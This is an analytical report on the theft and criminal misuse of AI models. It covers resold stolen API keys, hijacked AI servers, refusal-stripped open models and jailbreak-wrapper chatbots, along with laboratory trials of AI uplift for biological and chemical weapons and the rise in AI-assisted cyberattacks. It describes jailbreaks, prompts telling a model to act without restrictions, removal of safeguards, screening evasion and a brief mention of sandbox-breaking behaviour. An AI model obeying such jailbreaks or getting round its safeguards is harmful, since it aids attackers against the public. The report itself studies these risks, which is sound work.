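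The absence of known thefts is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen a leading model than that states haven't. Criminals who steal to make money have to find a buyer, which usually means telling people what they have, as TeamPCP did with Mistral's code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that criminals have stolen a leading model, and an 80% chance that such a theft would become public. Hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the suspected thief is a state, and the chance of the theft becoming public is 10%, the estimate should fall only from 20% to about 18%.

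A criminal group that stole a model for its own use would behave more like the state in this example. It would have no reason to advertise the model, so the first sign of the theft might be an attack. Even then, investigators might struggle to tell whether the attackers had used a stolen model or a publicly available one.

The record is also short. Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skills, dates only from April 2026. Thieves had less reason to target earlier models, so the several quiet years before then are weak evidence of how often they will try or succeed in the future.

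Mandatory reporting would make the absence of reported cases more informative. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) included the unauthorised copying of a model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Requiring developers to report such incidents would stop them from hiding thefts they knew about, but it wouldn't reveal thefts they hadn't noticed.

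## What criminals buy and sell: AI access, open models and stolen designs

Criminals mostly sell access to AI models, through someone else's account or server or under a brand name that makes an ordinary chatbot sound dangerous. None of the recent studies of criminal forums describes a sale of a leading closed model's weights.

### Stolen accounts and keys

An access key is a long password that lets a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. Google's threat researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The most advanced ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would cut the price to about $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

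Most advertised prices are less extreme. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation by the login-security company Okta, found discounts of 70% to 90%. A service named Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google thinks Jet Night can only make a profit by using stolen keys.

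Some groups in this trade break into companies and steal their API keys, and others pool the keys and sell subscriptions. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. An attacker also found an exposed control panel for an agent run by the AI evaluator METR, got the agent to reveal its key, and used it for about three weeks. METR put the value of the lost credits at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

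Estimates of the market's size are rough. Kasada (2026), a company that sells protection against automated fraud, counted 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day in early 2026 on the marketplaces it monitors, up from six per day three months earlier. A few bulk buyers could cause that jump, so it isn't good evidence about the whole market. Google's figures are more useful. Google saw more buyers and sellers during 2026, and the average advertised price of an account more than doubled, as Biometric Update notes. Demand is probably growing faster than supply, since prices rose even as the number of sellers grew.

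Many of the buyers aren't planning attacks, and some of the access isn't stolen. A service named Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers and used them to resell Anthropic's models. Kirk found that it had nearly 900 active users. Other resellers attract people in countries where the developers don't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The market's size is therefore better evidence that AI is expensive than that many people want to misuse it.

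Some buyers use stolen keys to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, who used them in a campaign against several victims. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found tools designed to run on stolen keys. With one tool, MONST3R-AI, the buyer enters the keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of computers to scan for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify.

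Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) adds that this setup avoids the provider's safety training. A stolen key alone can't avoid that training, but it removes most of the penalty for getting caught, because the developer will ban somebody else's account.

### Hijacked servers

Criminals also take over computers that can run AI. Some break into a company's cloud servers and install their own model. LB.ua reports that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said a Chinese cyber-espionage group was involved in one such case. Others search the internet for AI servers that their owners have left open and use whatever model they find.

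The security company Symantec studied this second group with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. In the summer of 2026 the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, they wanted the model to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The instructions included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety training, in case the server connected to a commercial model.

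The decoy carried out none of this, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not whether a real model would have managed it. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for models and trying stolen keys. One group can scan from many addresses, so there may be far fewer groups than addresses.

Someone who had stolen a model's weights could also run the model on hijacked servers to avoid leaving rental records. But a leading model needs so many expensive processors that their owner would probably notice the intrusion.

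### Open models without refusals

Skilled criminals are increasingly interested in open-weight models. Mentions of GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums Bitsight studied. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some edit the weights to remove refusals.

They can also download models that other people have already edited. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to identify more than 11,000 models without working safeguards on Hugging Face. People had downloaded 25 of them more than a million times each. But those figures greatly overstate criminal demand. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model that had no safeguards to begin with. Many people used the edited models for erotic role play. The researchers found only 32 listings related to such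 models on the three underground forums they searched.

Because the models are free, sellers are charging for convenience. The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 forum messages about AI and found subscriptions to "uncensored" models for $6 to $990 a month, according to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026). About 70% of these products were modified open-source models. The rest were public models with ready-made prompts for bypassing their restrictions.

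BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones, and none produced an attack tool that was ready to use. The best scripts had a sensible structure, but important parts didn't work. An experienced attacker could repair them and save some time, but a beginner wouldn't be able to fix them. BI.ZONE published these results in June 2026, so they don't cover the stronger open models released since then.

### Branded chatbots, and how often they are fake

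The best-known criminal chatbot is WormGPT. Its creator shut down the original in August 2023, and the later services that use its name share none of its code, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Many of these services are wrappers, which pass the customer's questions to an ordinary commercial model along with a jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox was also a wrapper, though its seller had advertised it as an independent model.

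In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg published a study of the leaked source code of one WormGPT service. They found that the service ran on Mistral-7B, a small model that is free to download. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* reports that the seller had advertised viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but that feature didn't exist. The advertised automatic scanning didn't exist either. The service summarised public articles about security, and its hidden instructions told the model to act as an AI without restrictions, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. More than 4,000 accounts had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

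Alongside Bitsight's findings, Help Net Security mentions a separate breach of a service named WormGPT, which exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users earlier in 2026. Several unrelated sellers use that name, so these figures and Bitsight's may be for different services.

Nobody has measured what share of criminal AI services are fraudulent. The closest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who bought access to eight models from each of three unofficial resellers and compared the answers with those of the genuine models. In 11 of the 24 cases (about 46%), the answers appeared to come from a different model. Two of the resellers, for example, offered a "GPT-5" that resembled a small version of GLM-4. The method was right 96% of the time in a trial with known models, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

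The rate could be higher or lower on criminal forums. The researchers chose popular resellers, and cheated customers on criminal forums have even less recourse because they can't easily complain to the police. Many of these customers are beginners who may not know they could get a similar model for free. BI.ZONE's Oleg Skulkin told Vedomosti that the most expensive services cost $1,000 a month.

Researchers also disagree about whether the branded chatbots are becoming more important. The Russian company Red Security examined more than 700,000 forum adverts from October 2025 to October 2026. The number offering packaged AI services tripled, and sellers advertised WormGPT more than any other criminal model, according to CNews' *Red Security* (2026). But Bitsight found that mentions of branded chatbots fell by 8.7%. Ferguson, of the security company Forescout, says in ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard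 part of the attacker toolkit’* that criminals have "largely abandoned" the branded chatbots for jailbroken commercial models, open models and stolen subscriptions.

These findings may not conflict. Red Security counted adverts for many kinds of tool, including some for card fraud. Sellers can also advertise products that few people buy. The criminologist Benoît Dupont, who helped study 163 forum threads from 2025, warns in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) that "advertising does not mean adoption".

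*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides better evidence about adoption. The researchers collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read several thousand closely. Criminals mostly used mainstream products, and those with little skill preferred ready-made scripts to code written by a chatbot. The researchers also found encouraging evidence that developers' safeguards were limiting misuse. But their main sample ends before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it can't show what criminals would do with a model that strong.

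### Unauthorised use of Mythos

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was also a case of stolen access, because only Project Glasswing's members were supposed to have the model. News reports said the users belonged to a private online group and had used the model since launch day through a contractor's environment.

Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised on rud.is, confirms that contractors had unauthorised access for about two weeks. The details about the private group and launch day come from the news reports. The two-week duration is consistent with access starting on or near launch day but doesn't prove it.

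The users never had the model's weights, so they could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off their access. Transformer wrote in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the leak showed Anthropic's security practices "do not appear up to the task of safeguarding dangerous capabilities". This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic controlled access, because someone could plan many break-ins in two weeks with a model that finds unknown software flaws. It is a weaker criticism of how the company protects its weights.

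### Stolen access compared with a stolen copy

| | Stolen account or key | Hijacked server | Stolen copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | The developer or the account's owner | The server's owner | Nobody |
| Records of use | On the developer's servers, under the victim's name | On the server, if its owner keeps any | Only what the thief keeps, and any hardware rental |
| Hardware the user needs | An ordinary computer | The victim's server | Many costly processors for a leading model |
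| Safeguards | The developer's stay in place | Depend on the model | The thief can remove them |

A developer can cut off stolen access only after somebody notices the theft. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that AI providers often bill at the end of a cycle, so a victim may not learn of a theft until the thief has run up a large charge. Cancelling stolen keys disrupts the market. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts. But a seller who guarantees a replacement can soon have a customer working again.

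The records let a developer see what an intruder asked for, which investigators could never do if the thief ran a stolen copy in private. But the account belongs to a victim, which Kirk notes makes it much harder to trace an attack to its source.

Stolen access is also far cheaper. A Jet Night subscription costs $60 a month, while Lambert puts the cost of running a model the size of Mythos at $10,000 a day. A criminal who wants help with fraud or ordinary hacking therefore has little reason to steal weights. A stolen copy would be most valuable to a group whose requests a hosted model would refuse and its developer might report, such as one trying to make a pathogen. But that group wouldn't need to steal anything either if an open model with its refusals removed were good enough.

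### The A. Q. Khan network

The closest precedent for a black market in stolen models is the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold stolen weapon designs. In the early 1970s Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He had access to designs for its centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce uranium for power stations or bombs. He went home in 1975 with copies of the designs and details of the companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used them to start its own enrichment programme.

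For about 16 years, starting around 1987, Khan and a group of foreign middlemen sold the technology to other governments. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts. North Korea received centrifuges and designs. Libya ordered enough equipment for a large enrichment plant, and also got nuclear warhead drawings that had originally come from China. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

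The buyers had very different results. International inspectors found that Libya had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had never enriched uranium. Much of the equipment was still in boxes, and Libya told the inspectors that it had nobody qualified to assess the warhead drawings. Iran had more engineers, but almost twenty years passed between its first purchase and its announcement in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. North Korea's nuclear scientists were already experienced, and in 2010 the country showed visiting Americans a modern centrifuge plant.

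Both sides of the dispute over AI can cite this history. Khan's theft helped three more governments over the following decades, and nobody could take the designs back. Investigators later found electronic copies of warhead designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family that had worked for the network, and couldn't be sure who else had copies. But Libya's failure shows that a buyer may need skilled people and working factories far more than the design.

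The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make stolen software more worrying. Khan's customers bought plans and parts for centrifuges, which were very hard to build, while a copy of a model's weights works as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable processors, which are ordinary commercial goods that a group can rent. Centrifuge parts had to travel by ship, where governments could seize them, but a thief can send weights over the internet. Khan's customers were also governments with large budgets, whereas copying a file for a small group costs almost nothing.

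A model can also answer questions, so it might supply some of the expertise that Libya lacked. But it can't supply a laboratory, so a group trying to make a pathogen could still fail as Libya did with its centrifuges. Libya's experience is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, which may not require manufacturing anything.

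## Whether an unrestricted model lets a small group build a weapon

How much an AI model would help a small group depends on the weapon, because different weapons are hard to make for different reasons.

### What limits a small group

To build a weapon, a small group needs knowledge, which it can get by reading or asking, and hands-on skill, which comes from practice. Researchers often call this skill tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced biologist can see that cells are unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how. The group also needs materials and equipment, and it has to avoid notice until the work is done.

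| Weapon | Knowledge | Hands-on skill | Materials and equipment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The main barrier | Little, and a model can do much of the work itself | Computers and internet access | Fairly easy until the attack starts |
| Biological | A serious barrier, though much is public | A serious barrier for beginners | A working laboratory, increasingly affordable | Possible, because the work can be small |
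| Chemical | Mostly old and public | Considerable, and mistakes can injure the makers | Larger quantities, including ingredients that governments monitor | Harder, because purchases and accidents attract attention |
| Nuclear | Considerable, but rarely what stops a group | A large engineering team | The main barrier: enriched uranium or plutonium | Very hard |

A model can supply much of the knowledge but only part of the hands-on skill. Someone can send it a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, but they still have to repeat the experiment themselves. It can advise a group on how to find materials and stay hidden, but the group still has to do both. A stolen model would therefore help most with cyberattacks and least with nuclear weapons.

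Biological weapons get the most attention because a model might lower a barrier to building them and the possible harm is very large. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) puts them first because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because materials have become less of an obstacle as made-to-order DNA and standard laboratory kits have become cheaper.

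Biological attacks are also rare because few people want to carry them out. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, such people rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. A model may reduce the training that a motivated person needs, though it doesn't give anyone a motive.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than most small groups. It had thousands of members, including scientists with graduate training, and bought equipment through front companies. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried to make biological and chemical weapons.

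The cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members sprayed bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but scientists who later tested a sample found a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. Its chemical attacks, using the nerve agent sarin, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Another victim of the subway attack died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands more people needed treatment. The cult had hoped to kill many more people and had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly.

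Better advice might have prevented the mistake with the bacteria, because a competent microbiologist could have told the cult that its strain was harmless. It might also have solved some of the plant's engineering problems, but it would have done less to protect the cult from the police. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. It made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a raid. That sarin was impure, and members had only a crude way to release it.

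Historians disagree about why the biological programme failed. Some think the cult sprayed the harmless strain by mistake, while others think it may have been a trial run. They also disagree about what to learn from the failure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, which compared the threat from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, where several harmless attempts are weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), puts more weight on practical skill, teamwork and the difficulty of managing secret work.

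If Danzig is right, a model that caught a few bad errors could be very valuable to such a group. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it would help much less, because the group would still have to build a competent team and keep it working in secret. Aum is a single case and its members had no such model, so it can't show which of them is right.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of tasks for eight weeks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus.

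Active Site let 76 of the participants use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. This makes the trial a reasonable test of how much a model could help beginners without its developer's filters.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. That difference of 1.4 percentage points is small enough that it could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, except one.

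So few people finished that the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it doesn't rule out that the models helped.

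The trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody had to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways. Participants worked four hours a day, couldn't study the subject at home and had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined group could spend much longer working, studying and learning to use AI.

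### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes the result partly to the models' mistakes. People who doubted the danger had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill. The finding comes from researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and at RAND, who read participants' conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks.

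They looked closely at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Choosing the pieces takes only a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%.

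That figure may overstate the benefit of better advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

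A much smaller laboratory study is another reason not to rely too heavily on the hands-on barrier. In 2024 Anthropic tested eight people on basic biology tasks, some with its Claude model and some with only the internet. The company saw no benefit from using Claude, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. The study was too small and the tasks too simple to show much about weapons, but the result suggests that beginners can learn some laboratory skills without a teacher.

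### Trials of written plans

Models help people more with writing a plan than with carrying one out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Anthropic has also run several trials, including two with biology PhDs that it described when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
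|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Internet only | Write a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success with AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Internet only | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, in up to two days | Much higher scores and far fewer critical failures with Claude |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with the older Opus 4.6 and 6 without AI | Internet only, and the older model | Write a complete virology protocol in 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6; nobody wrote a complete protocol |
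| Anthropic, April 2026 | 10 PhD biologists with Mythos Preview | No control group | Plan a catastrophic attack in up to 16 hours | No plan that graders thought both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

The institute's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol (an invented figure), the ratio would imply that about 54% of the AI group did. That is still a large effect, and the margin of error, from 2.8 to 7.9, leaves little doubt that the models helped.

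These trials also bear on a dispute between biosecurity experts and AI companies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. The internet groups in the trials had the same public information and did worse, so a model can help even when the facts are public, because it saves people from having to find, select and combine them.

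The developers' trials are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports groups of eight to ten people in Anthropic's 2025 trial and lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers. Small groups can produce odd results, and in Anthropic's virology trials, people who used Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors (5.6) than those who used the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6). The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to use its 16 hours, which may explain part of the difference.

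Graders also saw Mythos Preview develop unworkable ideas without challenging them. This is a serious weakness when the user doesn't know the subject. Aum's scientists were reluctant to contradict their leader, and a model that only elaborated his ideas could have made their mistakes worse.

Later models have improved only modestly by these measures. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it reported that biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert useful time. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist. In November's tests of Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model,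 up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for this risk. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. Anthropic finds this hard to judge with confidence, so it protects its strongest models as if they could give such help. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few specialists able to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to beginners. These safeguards were precautions and don't mean that anyone has shown a beginner making a weapon with a model.

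The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials point different ways

Part of the difference comes from the person using the model. One widely used test covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, but beginners using AI models scored only 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The scores come from different studies and models, so the gap isn't exact, but it suggests that much of a model's knowledge never reaches a beginner.

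Beginners may leave out an important detail when they ask for help, or fail to notice a wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never sent the models a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's advice caught its errors, while other users carried them forward.

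The tests also measure different things, because a grader can give partial credit to a plan containing a mistake that would make the experiment fail. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a weapon takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole project has less than a 1% chance of success. She concludes that an unskilled group with help on some of the steps would still have extremely low odds.

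The calculation is right, but small changes to its assumptions greatly change the result. If a model raised the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, almost six times as high. If the group could try each step up to three times, and the tries were independent, its chance would be about 39% even without a model. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who doesn't understand a failure will probably repeat it. Good troubleshooting advice could therefore help a patient group more than a good initial plan.

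Laboratory trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with only the internet, while Anthropic's own 2025 trial found a large one. A finding that a model helps will probably hold for newer models too, but a finding of no effect may hold only for the models tested.

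Even if a model made people much more successful in the laboratory, the danger might rise by less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. Given that result, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is a judgement, and the same kind of forecasters had overestimated how well participants would do in the first trial. But it makes sense that the risk would rise less than laboratory success, because a group would still need a motive, materials and secrecy.

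The largest gap in the evidence is about people with some training. The laboratory trials used beginners, and the trials with PhD biologists stopped at written plans. A small group that seriously wanted a biological weapon would probably try to recruit a biologist, as Aum did. That biologist would be better than a beginner at spotting a model's mistakes and might need help with only a few unfamiliar steps.

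### Specialised design tools

Besides chatbots, AI tools trained on chemical or biological data could also help with weapons. Scientists use these tools to propose new molecules, proteins or DNA sequences. They are mainly useful to people who already know what to do with a design, so they are more likely to help a specialist make a new weapon than to help a beginner make a known one.

The best-known warning came in 2022 from researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Their drug-discovery software normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed it to favour toxicity, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect a useful tool, but the researchers didn't make any of the molecules. The software only predicted toxicity, and making the molecules would require materials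 and skill that it didn't provide.

Biological design has since produced results that work outside a computer. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic data to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. This shows that AI can write the whole genome of a simple virus. It doesn't show that a small group could design a virus that infects people, because bacteriophages don't infect people and the researchers had expert skills and good laboratories.

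Specialised models can also be much smaller than leading chatbots, so more people can afford to train or run one. Securing the weights of a large general model does not stop people from using a small design model that someone else publishes.

General models are also starting to do some of this specialist work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an unpublished task that involved predicting how RNA sequences would behave and designing better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for such work. Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to the leading human experts on both parts. The result is promising for medicine, but it also means a stolen general model might have some of the abilities of a design tool.

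A biological design can't do harm until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) used protein design tools to rewrite known dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The team helped develop a patch before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody tested those versions in a laboratory, so it isn't clear how many would have been dangerous.

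General models have had mixed success in similar tests. Mythos Preview could design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly, or fragments that would get past screening, but not fragments that reliably did both. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten test pathogens. The company plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

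DNA screening is useful because it applies no matter which model a group has, even a stolen one. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Screening works less well if a customer can find a supplier that doesn't do it.

So far there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. People would still have to do most of the physical work.

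### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

A model can carry out a cyberattack as well as advise on one, because the work consists of reading and writing code. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. By then, one model had also completed a task meant for people with more than ten years' experience.

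Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, and the model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A security firm also reported that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but it used to take a skilled person.

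Cybersecurity also has a record of real attacks, which biology lacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

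Japan's figures suggest how large the increase may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Experts think AI played a part in many of the breaches, but nobody has established how many. Breach reports are also an imperfect count of attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

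The FBI's alert of 5 December is more relevant to the fear of mass harm. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A successful attack on infrastructure such as power or water could endanger lives. But criminals have targeted such organisations for years, often to demand a ransom, and a campaign can target a power company without being able to cut off the power.

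Most of this record therefore concerns ordinary crime done faster and more cheaply. That is still serious, because a hospital that loses its records is harmed just as much by an old method as by a new one. But it differs from a small group gaining an ability that only governments had before, such as finding a series of unknown flaws and using them to shut down a country's power supply.

OpenAI's test agents came nearer to that in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. They had large numbers of copies and a leading developer's computing power, which few criminal groups could afford. A group with a stolen model and enough money to run it might attempt something similar. Its success would depend partly on how well defenders had already used similar models to repair their systems.

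The attackers in the British warning didn't need a stolen model, so better protection of the leading models' weights would have done little to stop them. Such protection would matter more against a group that wanted to find flaws that the models it could already get couldn't find.

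## How soon rivals and freely available models catch up

Withholding a model achieves little if somebody else soon publishes one just as good. Researchers found that in mid-2026 the best freely downloadable models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that came close, on some hard tests, to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

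### The British measurement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag by finding closed models that perform about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

The institute gave the models 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty: 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's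 Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

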